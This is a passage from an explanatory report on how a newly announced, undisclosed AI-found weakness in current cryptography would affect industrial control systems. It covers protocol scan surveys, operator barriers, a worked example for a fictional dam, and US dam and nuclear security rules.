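In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings concern cryptography already in use, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's NCSC on the discovery, and the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that it was new and valid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the NCSC's explanation that the discovery concerns algorithms in current use other than the lattice standards.

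Many people confused the two sets of findings because they became public in the same week. In the last days of November, a link to CIRG's unpublished statement set off rumours that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. Tangermann reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had begun examining that claim. The statement then turned out to be about lattices. When the NSA issued a warning two days later, Otto connected it with the lattice papers. The companies have since made clear that the warning referred to their undisclosed findings.

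A plant operator who confuses the lattice papers with the undisclosed findings may make the mistake of putting off the replacement cryptography, believing it is already broken. The lattice papers raise a distant doubt about the replacement, while the undisclosed findings raise a nearer one about the cryptography it replaces.

### What officials said about urgency

NSA (2026) issued the warning in its own notice and, on the same day, in a shorter joint statement with CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

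| Who | How serious | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | "A significant threat", counting the discoveries together with quantum computing | Operators and suppliers of national security systems, immediately |
| NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 2 December, quoted by Otto | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry, quickly |
| NCSC, quoted by Otto and Constantin | A valid discovery, but no immediate threat | Organisations with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up; for most others, "a measured approach" |
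| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Everyone; both companies are bringing their own switch forward by years |

The two American statements are compatible, although The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The NSA was describing a danger that includes quantum computers, which may take years to arrive. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be true if a few well-funded groups could carry out an attack today, or if an attack became practical in three years. A dam operator therefore can't treat it as an assurance about their own dam.

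The NSA's notice mentions critical infrastructure only in a list of the many things that depend on cryptography, and it does not say that the discoveries expose any power station or waterworks. Its instructions are for national security systems, which are mostly military and intelligence networks and do not normally include a city's water utility. The NCSC's advice is more useful here because it names critical systems as a reason to move faster.

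### Old keys in equipment that lasts for decades

The RSA-1024 results matter for long-lived equipment even if the undisclosed findings turn out to be minor. The NSA warns that the cryptography that checks a device's firmware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A controller from the early 2000s might trust a 1,024-bit key that the manufacturer built into its hardware. Anyone who factored that key could sign an update that every device with the same key would accept. The $30 million would then buy access to a whole product line, although the attacker would still have to deliver the forged update to each plant.

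Antipov notes that NIST's rules forbid making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still permit checking old ones. That is reasonable for an archive of signed contracts, whose owner may have other evidence of when they were signed. A controller usually has no such evidence, so the rules don't prevent it from accepting a signature forged tomorrow as a genuine one from 2005.

Operators who can't replace such a device can still make the forgery hard to use. They can block firmware updates over the network and leave the controller's key switch on "Run". When an update is needed, a technician can carry it to the site and compare its hash with one the manufacturer supplied separately, for example on paper. This check is safe against a factoring adversary because factoring doesn't break hash functions. It also costs far less than replacing a controller in a working power station.

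### What the silence leaves open

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break any standard or only reduce its margin of safety. The grade of adversary depends on the answer, because a factoring adversary exists if someone can now defeat RSA or elliptic curves at full key length, but longer keys might be enough if the new methods only save some work.

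The official advice is to adopt post-quantum standards, which replace RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic curves but not AES. That advice makes most sense if the weaknesses are in public-key methods. NIST's post-quantum standards also include a signature scheme that relies entirely on hash functions, so if the companies are right that those standards are unaffected, the scheme's hash functions should be sound too. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048. Elliptic curves are therefore an obvious candidate, but The Rupture Brief observes that the joint statement does not say whether they are affected, and nobody outside the small group with access can responsibly name the algorithm.

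It is also impossible to tell how long the methods will stay secret. The companies withheld them to give defenders time, and publishing a working attack before anyone could replace the cryptography would be worse. But two laboratories independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third with similar models could do the same. The companies acknowledge this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

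Secrecy also makes defenders' work harder. A utility with a limited budget can't tell whether to start with its VPN tunnels, its engineers' logins or its firmware, because these may use different algorithms. Outside experts can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, whereas CIRG could do so with the lattice papers. CIRG has asked AI companies to share which systems they attacked, how much effort they put in and which systems withstood the attacks. A list of the systems that withstood them would help utilities choose replacements and would reveal less to attackers than a description of the methods.

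In the meantime, utilities can add some protection without knowing the algorithm. Many VPN products let engineers install a long random shared key at both ends and combine it with the usual public-key exchange. An attacker who breaks the public-key part still cannot read the traffic or pose as the control centre without the installed key. A utility could start with the tunnels that carry commands to its most dangerous equipment.

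## Surveys and network scans: how much cryptography control systems use

Breaking cryptography harms only equipment that uses it, and much control equipment doesn't. Researchers have measured this by scanning the internet for controllers and monitoring industrial traffic, and CISA has asked operators why they don't use cryptography. In a 2021 scan, only about one in 250 exposed devices using older industrial protocols offered an encrypted connection.

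### When the protocols gained cryptography

Engineers designed the oldest of these protocols for cables inside one plant, where only someone already on site could send a message. Vendors later adapted them to run over ordinary computer networks, and later still added security, mostly by wrapping the messages in TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects web pages. *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022) gives most of the dates below and counts the hosts (devices answering at an internet address) that used each version.

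| Protocol | Typical use | First version | Secured version | Hosts on the standard version, 2021 | Hosts on the TLS version, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | Factories, energy, buildings | 1979 | 2018 | 30,083 | 0 |
| DNP3 | Electricity and water in North America | 1993 | 2014 | 503 | 5 |
| IEC 60870-5-104 | Electricity grids | 2000 (predecessor 1995) | 2014 | 4,484 | 1 |
| EtherNet/IP | Factory automation | 2001 | 2015 | 1,613 | 111 |
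| Siemens S7 | Siemens controllers | 2004 or earlier | 2014 (S7CommPlus), 2016 (TLS) | 6,507 | 1 |
| OPC UA | Linking different makers' equipment | 2006 (released 2008) | Built in from the start | 2,193 | 0 |

The zero for OPC UA is misleading, because its standard version has encryption and signatures of its own and doesn't need TLS.

Most of these dates are later than one would expect from CISA's statement, quoted by MeriTalk, that secure versions have existed for over two decades. The table leaves out some mechanisms, such as DNP3's Secure Authentication, but the secured version of Modbus is only eight years old, and many controllers in use are older than that. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) describes the adoption of secure Modbus as still limited, but understandably so given how long industrial equipment lasts. Some equipment cannot be upgraded. Siemens delivered S7CommPlus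 as a firmware update, but Rodda and Mavroudis point out that the update does not work on the company's older S7-300 controllers.

TLS and OPC UA both use certificates to identify devices. An adversary that can factor large numbers could therefore defeat even the protocols secured this way, unless their makers have moved to post-quantum signatures.

### What scans of the internet found

A scanner sends a short message to every address on the internet and records which ones reply. Between April and July 2021, Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned about 3.7 billion addresses on the 20 ports (numbered channels) that ten industrial and messaging protocols normally use. When a host replied, they tried to open a TLS connection and then sent a valid message in the protocol itself. This last step ruled out nearly all of the hosts. For example, about 2.86 million addresses had Modbus's usual port open,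 but only some 30,000 hosts replied in Modbus.

They found 967,551 deployments, of which 6.5 percent offered TLS. This figure is a poor guide to power stations or waterworks, because about nine-tenths of the deployments used MQTT, AMQP or CoAP, general messaging protocols that also connect household gadgets. Among deployments using traditional industrial protocols, 0.4 percent offered TLS.

The same caution applies to another of their findings, that 42 percent of the hosts with TLS had security deficits such as obsolete ciphers, reused certificates or missing access control. Almost all the hosts with TLS were messaging servers. The 111 EtherNet/IP hosts, however, all refused weak ciphers, probably because the manufacturer had configured them that way. The group is small, but the result suggests that secure factory settings achieve more than instructions in a manual about what operators should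 switch on.

A well-protected controller might reject a connection from an unknown client before revealing which protocol it uses, and the scan would then miss it. To look for such controllers, the researchers inspected the certificates of hosts that had rejected their connections, and found none that indicated industrial use. Certificates don't have to identify the owner's business, so the scan may still have missed some controllers, but a large number seems unlikely.

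Hosts that offer TLS do not always check who is connecting. Only 11 percent of the TLS hosts requested a certificate from the client, and a quarter of those accepted one that the researchers had made themselves. Without a certificate check or a password, a controller cannot verify who is sending it commands, even though the engineer can confirm that it is the right controller.

Many OPC UA servers are insecure even though the protocol has included security from the beginning. In *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2020) scanned for these servers every week for seven months and examined 1,114 in the last scan. They found configuration problems in 92 percent, but that figure covers a broad range of problems. More importantly, about half the servers could not provide a connection that was secure by current standards, because 270 offered no security at all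 and 280 offered only methods deprecated in 2017. The deprecated methods also permit 1,024-bit RSA keys, which a well-funded attacker might now be able to break. Only 16 servers required strong methods.

Several hundred devices also shared a single certificate. Anyone who extracted the private key from one of them could pose as any of the others without breaking the cryptography.

More recent studies have mostly counted exposed devices without measuring their encryption. Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan, a search engine that stores the replies devices give to its scanners, and found 68,243 devices on fifteen protocols, with Modbus the most common. For EtherNet/IP, those replies do not show whether the optional security is on. The share of devices with encryption may well have risen since 2021, when secure Modbus was only three years old, but these counts can't show whether it has.

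Network scans show how slowly owners update control equipment. About 1,200 controllers in one product family were still running firmware with a serious flaw more than seven years after the flaw became public in January 2018. The same neglect would delay a firmware update that replaced broken cryptography.

The scanning company Censys counted about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in early 2026, roughly 4 percent more than in 2024, according to its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). The total differs from Shodan's partly because the two companies scan differently and the studies cover different protocols.

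### Decoys, modems and private networks

Some of these hosts are decoys, known as honeypots, that security researchers set up to imitate controllers and record attacks. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, looked for honeypots among about 150,000 hosts in Censys's data. They were suspicious of hosts in commercial data centres, where industrial controllers are unlikely to be installed, and of hosts with dozens of unrelated services. By these and other signs, about 15 percent of the hosts were probably decoys in April 2024 and 25 percent in January 2025. For one rare protocol, the share was 92 percent.

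Malnati (2026), in *Automated Detection of ICS Honeypots*, labelled about a quarter of active hosts as decoy-like, but could confirm only 7,090 as decoys, from an error in how they imitated a protocol. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used Censys's data and Mladenov helped supervise Malnati's work. If about a quarter of Censys's 134,000 hosts are decoys, roughly 100,000 are real.

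Even a real host may not be the controller itself. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) compared four counts of exposed Rockwell Automation controllers in the United States, which ranged from 1,610 to 3,891. In the worldwide data, at least a third of the matching hosts were cellular modems that passed messages on to a controller behind them. Many sites also had several addresses, and grouping neighbouring ones reduced a sample of 434 hosts to 285 likely installations. Links also came and went, so a one-time collection found 1,512 controllers while a month-long one found 2,810.

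A water utility should check for exposed devices on several days, because a check on one day can miss some. It should also ask its contractors which modems they have installed, since one fitted years ago may not appear on any inventory. Securing the controller is not enough if the modem's own login page is open to the internet.

A scan also doesn't show whether a device matters. Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report* describes an earlier Censys study of more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States. Over half used protocols for building controls such as heating and lighting, while about 18,000 others were more likely to control industrial processes. A scanner can identify a controller's model, but usually not whether it operates a floodgate or a fountain. Operators' screens are easier to interpret, and nearly half of the screens that Censys linked to water and wastewater systems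 would have let anyone change settings without logging in.

Researchers who find such a device often can't warn its owner. About 70 percent of the hosts in Censys's 2026 count were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered contact is usually the telephone company. Mladenov and colleagues reached one of the largest energy providers in Northern Europe, which confirmed that it had exposed a device by accident. They also wrote to four industrial plants in Germany, but after ninety days none had replied and the controllers were still online.

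The largest gap in internet scans is equipment that does not reply to unsolicited connections. In *Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis*, Barbieri, Conti and colleagues (2020) sampled traffic at an internet exchange, where separate networks pass data to one another. Shodan had listed fewer than 2 percent of the hosts they saw exchanging industrial messages. Of the industrial hosts they identified, 75.6 percent used neither encryption nor any protection against tampering.

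That leaves about a quarter with some protection, far more than the 0.4 percent in the later scan. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in method and period, but it makes sense that devices accepting connections from anyone would be among the worst protected. Even an observer at an internet exchange cannot see inside a VPN tunnel or observe messages that stay within a plant. The scans are therefore good evidence that much unprotected equipment exists, but they help little in judging any particular dam or nuclear power station.

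### Why operators leave secure versions unused

CISA interviewed operators, including some whose networks scanners cannot reach, and published the results in February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), CISA worked with equipment manufacturers and standards bodies, and asked owners what motivated them to secure their communications and what stopped them.

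Cost was one of the main obstacles. Help Net Security reports that operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support secure communication could cost as much as the original component, sometimes with licence fees on top. They might also need faster hardware, staff training and a system for managing certificates. Many preferred to spend the money on segmentation and monitoring, whose costs were easier to predict and justify. This is a defensible choice for a utility with old controllers and a small budget, although anyone who gets through those defences can still send commands to the controllers.

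Certificates cause trouble partly because nobody is clearly in charge of them. Operators look after the field equipment and security staff look after the certificates, so a renewal can be missed. That could cause a safety message to be discarded, which operators fear. Most of those interviewed also needed an outside contractor to set certificates up.

Confusion between signing and encryption adds to the reluctance. Operators who thought they had to encrypt everything also worried about overloading slow field networks, although signing alone would stop forged commands.

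Interviews can't establish how common each of these reasons is, but the reasons fit the scan results. The security extension for EtherNet/IP is off by default, and the OPC UA servers offered secure methods that their owners had not enforced. CISA wants manufacturers to include secure communication by default and to publish performance measurements so buyers can see whether signing will slow a device down.

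### Where a cryptographic break would matter

When a controller uses plain Modbus, the barrier for an attacker is reaching its network. According to Cheek's account of the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities, the intruders got access because the devices were reachable from the public internet. Many people look for such devices. Carbajal, Faultersack and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data*, sampled traffic sent to about half a million unused internet addresses, which nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. The share aimed at ports associated with industrial systems rose from 0.82 percent in 2021 to 1.51 percent in 2025. Some of this traffic will have come from search engines and researchers rather than would-be attackers.

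Owners who want remote access without such exposure usually put the cryptography at the edge of the network, in a VPN or a gateway. CISA calls the gateway approach "wrapping". The old protocol stays in place on each side, and the gateways authenticate and protect the traffic between the two sides. This is cheaper than replacing every controller, but the messages have no protection once they leave the receiving gateway. Remote access is also becoming more common. Rodda and Mavroudis cite a survey by the security company Fortinet in which 54 percent of businesses had remote access to their OT in 2024, up from 40 percent in 2022.

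A survey of controllers can miss how much a plant depends on cryptography. If a single VPN separates three hundred Modbus controllers from the internet, the survey would find no cryptography, and a scan from outside would find only the VPN.

Utilities still have reason to use the secured protocols. If someone broke the cryptography in secure Modbus, the controller would be about as exposed as one that uses plain Modbus today. Until then, an intruder who got past the VPN would also have to get past the protocol's cryptography. The utility would be worse off only if it had removed a firewall or connected the controller directly to the internet because it trusted the new protocol.

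CISA advises operators who can't secure everything at once to start with remote access and firmware uploads. A cryptographic break would do much of its damage there too, so a utility can follow this advice without knowing which algorithm is weak. To reduce the risk of paying for the upgrade twice, it should also ask for equipment with crypto-agility, meaning that engineers can change the cryptographic method without replacing the device.

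## Dependency analysis: where cryptography is the only barrier, worked through for a dam

An owner needs to know what would happen at a particular site if its cryptography failed, and scans that count the equipment using cryptography can't show this. The "rare critical instances" in which CISA considers OT exposed are most likely to be sites where a public-key check guards something dangerous and nothing else would stop a false command. To find them, engineers can list every decision a machine makes by checking a key and ask what would happen if someone could pass that check with a forgery.

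### What each check decides

Remote access is the most exposed of the uses that CISA lists. When a control room opens a VPN tunnel to a distant site, it typically proves its identity by signing fresh data with its private key. The site accepts the connection only if the signature is valid. An adversary who can forge the signature can connect as the control room, and one who is also on the route between the two ends can pose as each to the other. CISA warns that such an attacker might control a device while misrepresenting its behaviour to the people supervising it. For example, the operator's screen could show equipment at rest while it is moving.

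Before a device replaces its firmware, the software built into it, it checks that the new file came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs a hash of the file, and the device computes the hash itself and compares it with the signed one. An attacker who could forge the signature would still have to deliver the file, so forged firmware is more useful for staying inside a plant than for getting in.

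Many newer computers make a similar check, called Secure Boot, every time they start. A small program that nobody can change verifies the next program before running it, and each program then verifies the one after it, up to the operating system. Malware that passes these checks can persist because antivirus software runs on top of the operating system and can easily miss changes beneath it. This matters more for operators' screens, servers and engineers' workstations than for old controllers, many of which have no start-up check to defeat. Owners can keep a clean spare on a shelf, loaded from a verified copy, so that staff can replace a suspect machine without relying on its own status reports.

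The manufacturer writes a controller's firmware, but the plant's own engineers write its control logic, the rules it follows. They often use ladder logic, a notation that resembles a wiring diagram. Some plants use public-key cryptography to control who may edit these rules or the automatic emergency procedures. An attacker who can forge that permission can remove a limit that the engineers programmed, and the change will remain after the attacker disconnects. A log of operators' commands would not show this change, so owners should also log program changes and regularly compare the running program with a copy kept offline.

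Newer protocols such as OPC UA and secure Modbus use certificates to verify which machine sent a message. If an attacker can forge the certificates, the controller's safety again depends on who can reach it.

CISA's remaining examples concern stored information, such as design documents, network configurations and databases of past readings. Here the check controls who may read a file. An attacker who forges permission can't move equipment directly, but may learn how the plant works or find a password that lets them move it. Some plants also use their databases to confirm that safety mechanisms work. There, an attacker who can alter the records is more dangerous than one who can only read them, because engineers might leave a faulty device in service.

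### Recorded traffic

An attacker who can't yet break a tunnel's key exchange can record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later, once they can break the exchange. CISA's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) calls this "catch-and-exploit". The danger is serious for medical records, which need to stay private for a lifetime, but smaller for gate commands, because hardly anyone will care ten years later how far a gate opened.

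CISA lists 18 national functions that depend on industrial control systems, including generating electricity and supplying water, and nine that need long-term confidentiality, including law enforcement and access to medical records. No function is on both lists. CISA adds that organisations rarely transmit the secrets they must keep longest, so an eavesdropper may never be able to record them.

Forgery has no such retroactive effect, so someone who breaks a signature method in 2030 cannot use the break to move a gate in 2026. But after the break, the danger lasts as long as any device trusts the old key. For a controller that may be decades, and replacing the signatures is slow.

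Some recorded traffic remains useful to an eavesdropper. A dam's drawings stay accurate for as long as the dam stands, and an engineer's password may stay the same for years. Changing passwords solves part of this problem, but if staff send the new ones through the old tunnel, an eavesdropper can record those too. The owner should replace or strengthen the tunnel's key exchange before changing the passwords, or deliver the new ones by hand.

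### Dams with and without remote gates

A spillway is the channel through which a dam releases water it can't store. Many spillways are overflow crests with no moving parts, and others have gates that someone has to stand beside to open. Breaking cryptography does not let an outsider control either kind.

The United States has 91,827 dams, according to CyberScoop, and about 2,500 of them come under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most non-federal hydropower. Federal agencies set the rules for their own dams. FERC (2016) begins its cybersecurity rules by asking whether an owner uses automated or remote control for instruments, power generation or water, and whether the dam's computers connect to those of another dam. It classes systems with no remote monitoring or control as non-critical and does not require its cybersecurity measures for them, but the owner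 must check every year that they still have neither.

Even very important dams may have little remote control. *Selected Hydropower Dams at Increased Risk from Insider Threats* (U.S. Department of the Interior Office of Inspector General, 2018) reviews the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs five hydropower dams that the government classes as critical infrastructure. Only two of the five relied on a computer system to operate generators, gates and outlet valves remotely. Inspectors found no malware in the system's network traffic or computer memory. They also found no connection to the internet or to the bureau's business network, so they rated the risk from outside as low.

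The inspectors rated the risk from insiders as high. Of the 25 employees at the operations centre, 13 could use an account with full administrative powers, though only five had administrative duties in their job descriptions. There were also 18 administrator accounts, each shared by 11 people, so it was impossible to tell who had changed what. The bureau rejected three of the inspectors' five recommendations and accepted the other two only in part.

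Isolating a dam's control network from the internet is a real obstacle to an adversary who can break cryptography but has no way into the network. A disgruntled employee with a shared password needs no cryptographic skill. A control centre that operates distant dams also needs some link to them, and isolation from the internet does not by itself protect that link from someone who can reach the cable or radio.

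In its answers to dam owners, FERC (2020) discusses one owner's isolated network, in which a dedicated optical fibre linked the dam to its control room. FERC agreed that this did not count as remote operation, but advised locked doors and rules for memory sticks. Such a link may use no cryptography, in which case its security depends on the cable, the rooms at each end and any devices people plug in.

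Smaller hydropower sites are often less isolated. Wright (2024), in *Testimony of Virginia Wright*, told the US Senate that Idaho National Laboratory's work with these sites found control networks without critical protections and many sites that allowed remote access for maintenance. Many plants now run with few or no staff on site, which requires a remote connection. A VPN is most likely to be the only barrier at these sites.

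### A fictional dam

Larkfield Dam is an invented example. It has three spillway gates, each 6 metres high, and nobody works there at night. Operators 40 kilometres away control the gates through a VPN across the internet. The controller at the dam uses plain Modbus, so it executes any command that arrives through the VPN. A town of 3,000 people lies 12 kilometres downstream, and people fish from gravel bars just below the dam.

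| Decision | Cryptography behind it | If the check fails | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the control room connecting? | Public-key certificates and key exchange, then AES | An outsider reaches the dam's network | A switch at the dam set to "local" control; the gates' physical limits |
| Is this gate command genuine? | None beyond the tunnel | Gates open, or stay shut in a flood | Gate speed, hardwired limits, staff who can work the gates by hand |
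| Are these readings genuine? | None beyond the tunnel | Operators see closed gates and a normal water level | A river gauge on a separate network; someone looking at the river |
| Is this really the maintenance contractor? | Public-key login | An outsider gets an engineer's permissions | Unplugging the contractor's line when it is not in use |
| May this person change the control logic? | Certificate held on the engineer's workstation | Limits written in software disappear | Key switch on "Run", if the hardware enforces it; hardwired limits |
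| Did the manufacturer make this firmware? | RSA signature | The controller may misbehave and misreport for years | Updates only in person, with a separate hash check; hardwired limits |
| Is the workstation starting with sound software? | Public key stored in its hardware | Hidden software survives restarts | A clean spare; offline copies of the control program |
| May this person read the drawings and passwords? | Public-key login, AES for the files | An outsider learns how the dam works | No gate moves until someone uses what they have learned |

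The most important entries in the last column do not involve computers, but two of them, limit switches and gate speed, are easy to overrate because software can sometimes override them. A limit switch detects when a gate has reached the end of its travel. A changed control program can ignore the switch if it only sends a signal to the controller, but not if it cuts the motor's power directly. Similarly, no command can raise the top speed of a motor with fixed gearing, but software sets the speed of an adjustable drive.

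Wright recommends designing such protections by working backwards from the worst outcome, a method called Cyber-Informed Engineering. Engineers assume an attacker already controls the digital system and look for a physical or separately connected device that would still prevent the harm.

At Larkfield the worst outcome is that all three gates open at night. Suppose fixed gearing raises each gate by 0.3 metres a minute, so opening fully takes 20 minutes. A fully open gate releases 200 cubic metres of water a second. If the flow rises steadily as the gate opens, each gate adds 10 cubic metres a second every minute. The river normally carries 50 cubic metres a second. It covers the gravel bars at 150 and starts to flood the town at 450.

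Suppose the dam now has a hardwired interlock, a circuit that lets only one gate motor run at a time. A river gauge on its own network raises an alarm after 3 minutes, and an attendant who lives nearby needs another 15 minutes to reach the dam and cut power to the motors.

| At the dam | All gates moving together | One gate at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel bars under water after | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 10 minutes |
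| Flow when the attendant arrives, after 18 minutes | 590 m³/s | 230 m³/s |
| Flow high enough to flood the town after | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 40 minutes |

The attendant arrives well before the release can flood the town if the interlock is in place, but too late to keep the flow below flood level if it is not. The peak would flatten somewhat on its way downstream. At 2 metres a second, the water would take about 100 minutes to reach the town, which is enough time for a warning and perhaps an evacuation if somebody has noticed the release.

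The gauge matters as much as the interlock. If an attacker falsified the readings and Larkfield had no separate gauge, staff might not react until the next visit. The interlock would then delay the full release by 40 minutes but not prevent it. FERC accepts remote measurements as a safeguard only if they travel on a separate network and the owner can verify them. A gauge that reports through Larkfield's VPN could not be trusted once an attacker broke the VPN.

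None of these measures protects people on the gravel bars very well. *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* describes how a remotely controlled gate near Vancouver opened unexpectedly in October 2020. The flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and the river rose by 2.2 metres. One witness recalled that most of the rise took about three minutes. The water swept at least five people downstream, and a father and son died.

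Metro Vancouver, the dam's owner, identified a programming mistake in the gate's control system as the clearest cause, and no attacker was involved. A forged command that moved the gate the same way could have much the same effect. Cleveland's gate opens by releasing water from a chamber beneath it, so not every dam is protected by slow motors like those assumed for Larkfield.

After an unexpected release in 2002, Metro Vancouver added backup measurements, a downstream gauge and alarms for its operators. It considered a public warning system but decided against it because of technical difficulties. After the deaths, it installed an emergency override for the gate and temporary public alarms. Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program* gives 2027 as the target for a permanent system of lights, sirens and a visible river gauge. Larkfield would need a similar system, with its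 alarms triggered by the separate gauge.

### When a safeguard gets in the way

A gate that won't open can be worse than one that opens by mistake. FERC points out that if spillway gates stay closed in a flood, water may flow over an earth embankment and wash it away, releasing the whole reservoir. Even working cryptography gives little protection against this, because verifying that a command is genuine doesn't ensure that it reaches the gate. Larkfield's operators would need backup power and a way to raise the gates by hand.

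The interlock has a similar drawback, because opening all three gates in a real flood would take an hour instead of 20 minutes. That is acceptable if floods at Larkfield build up over half a day, but not if a storm can fill the reservoir in an hour. An engineer could add an override that works only for someone at the dam, and send staff there when the forecast is bad.

The simplest safeguard is to leave the switch at the dam on "local" whenever nobody expects to move the gates. Remote commands then have no effect, provided the switch breaks the circuit and isn't just an input to the controller. Wright describes how an intruder got into the small Bowman Dam in New York State through a cellular modem in 2013 but could not operate its sluice gate, because workers had disconnected the gate for maintenance. In 2025, intruders opened a valve at a Norwegian dam without breaking any cryptography.

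FERC allows dam owners to give up remote control altogether, and one owner told FERC that this would be cheaper than meeting its requirements. FERC warned that owner not to increase the time needed to open the gates in a large flood. Local control suits a dam with a resident operator better than one that staff can reach only by a road that floods.

### What the regulator asks for

FERC's method of judging consequences would still work against an adversary who can break cryptography, because the calculation starts after the attacker has succeeded, whether by stealing a password or forging a signature. Owners using it assume that every gate is fully open and that nobody responds for 48 hours. At Larkfield this would release about 104 million cubic metres, or less if the reservoir fell far enough to reduce the flow.

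A control system is critical if its compromise would endanger more than 60 people within 3 miles, more than 800 within 60 miles or more than 12,500 in all. It is also critical if its compromise would cause more than $300 million in damage or the loss of an essential service across more than one municipality. Larkfield's system is in this class because its compromise would endanger 3,000 townspeople. The owner could argue that the interlock, the gauge and the attendant would prevent the flood, and FERC might then lower the class to "operational". FERC would not lower it further, because even one gate can send a dangerous surge downstream.

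Critical systems need baseline measures plus some enhanced ones. These include separating the control network from the business network and the internet, restricting and reviewing remote connections, training staff, keeping backups and testing for weaknesses every year. None specifies a method of encryption or signature, so Larkfield could satisfy them all with a VPN that an adversary can break. The omission is understandable because the rules date from 2016 and apply to owners ranging from large utilities to private citizens, but compliance is weak evidence that a dam is protected against this danger.

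In April 2026 FERC's staff published a draft revision of its cybersecurity guidance for hydropower projects. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Draft Revised Cybersecurity Guidance for Hydropower Projects* (2026), the draft newly emphasizes a second proof of identity for remote access, risks from suppliers, and planning for equipment that manufacturers no longer support. Planning for unsupported equipment may help most, because those devices are the least likely to get new signature checks. A second proof of identity may help less, because it may itself rely on public-key methods. The draft is guidance, not regulation, although inspectors may come to treat it as a minimum.

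Few specialists are available to check any of this. In *Written Testimony of Terry Turpin*, Turpin (2024) told the Senate that FERC had created a security branch with four cybersecurity specialists. Their audits were due to cover the owners of 37 percent of non-federal hydropower capacity by the end of the 2024 financial year. In *Wyden Statement on Cybersecurity Threats to Critical Water Infrastructure*, Wyden (2024) said FERC had told his staff that it could not review the remaining dams within a decade.

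Wyden also objected that dams run only by on-site staff have no mandatory cybersecurity requirements. That gap matters less here, because these dams have no connection over which a distant attacker could send forged messages. It still matters, though, since FERC warns that a memory stick can infect a computer that has no network connection.

FERC's auditors already go through each owner's network diagrams to see where data travels and what protects it. Owners can do the same without waiting for an audit, writing down for each link which cryptographic method protects it and what else would stop the gates if that method failed. Links with no other safeguard are the ones to spend money on first.

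## Design rules and inspections: power plants and the electricity grid

Since 2009 a federal rule has required American nuclear plants to list their digital equipment, trace every connection to it and ask what an attacker could reach, much as the owner of Larkfield Dam would. The plants' strongest barriers are physical, so breaking cryptography would not by itself let an outsider send commands to a reactor. The electricity grid is harder to protect with physical barriers because control centres, substations and a growing number of household devices have to accept messages from a distance.

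### What the nuclear rule requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule 10 CFR 73.54, published in eCFR as *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" that plants adequately protect the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergency response. It also covers support equipment that could affect those systems. Plants must have several layers of defence and ensure that an attack does not stop protected equipment from doing its job, but the rule does not specify any encryption or signature method.

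"High assurance" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because NRC's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a manual for inspectors, treats it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". It also covers only the "design basis threat", the set of attackers a plant must be able to withstand. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise the security rules, describes that threat as focused on non-state actors. A plant may therefore not have to plan for a government that could break cryptography. Its physical barriers would work as well against that government as against any other attacker, but the plant can comply without showing how its logins and software updates would hold up.

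Engineers start by identifying "critical digital assets", the devices whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency response. A typical plant has hundreds of systems to consider. A 2022 draft of the NRC's guidance advises engineers to first assume the worst consequence, without counting existing safeguards, and then trace each cable to its end. The industry's trade association petitioned in 2014 for the rule to cover fewer systems, but the NRC (2021) refused.

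### Defensive levels and data diodes

The draft guidance describes an acceptable plant network as five concentric levels. Level 4 is the most secure and contains the safety and security systems. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. This numbering is the reverse of the Purdue model's, which gives the physical process the lowest number.

The NRC prefers that hardware enforce this direction. In a typical data diode, a light source on the Level 4 side shines through an optical fibre onto a sensor on the Level 3 side. Data cannot travel back through the diode because the Level 3 side has no light source and the Level 4 side has no sensor.

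Ordinary network software relies on acknowledgements from the receiver. A computer on the inner side of the diode therefore supplies them and sends the data across without confirmation that it arrived. Another computer on the outer side reassembles the data. Because the receiver cannot request missing data, the sending computer often includes extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

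An attacker who could break every cipher might still falsify readings after they leave the diode and mislead managers or emergency officials elsewhere. The guidance does not place emergency communications in Level 4, and some of them must reach people off site. Plants need a separate way to pass on the same information, such as a telephone call to a known person in the control room.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

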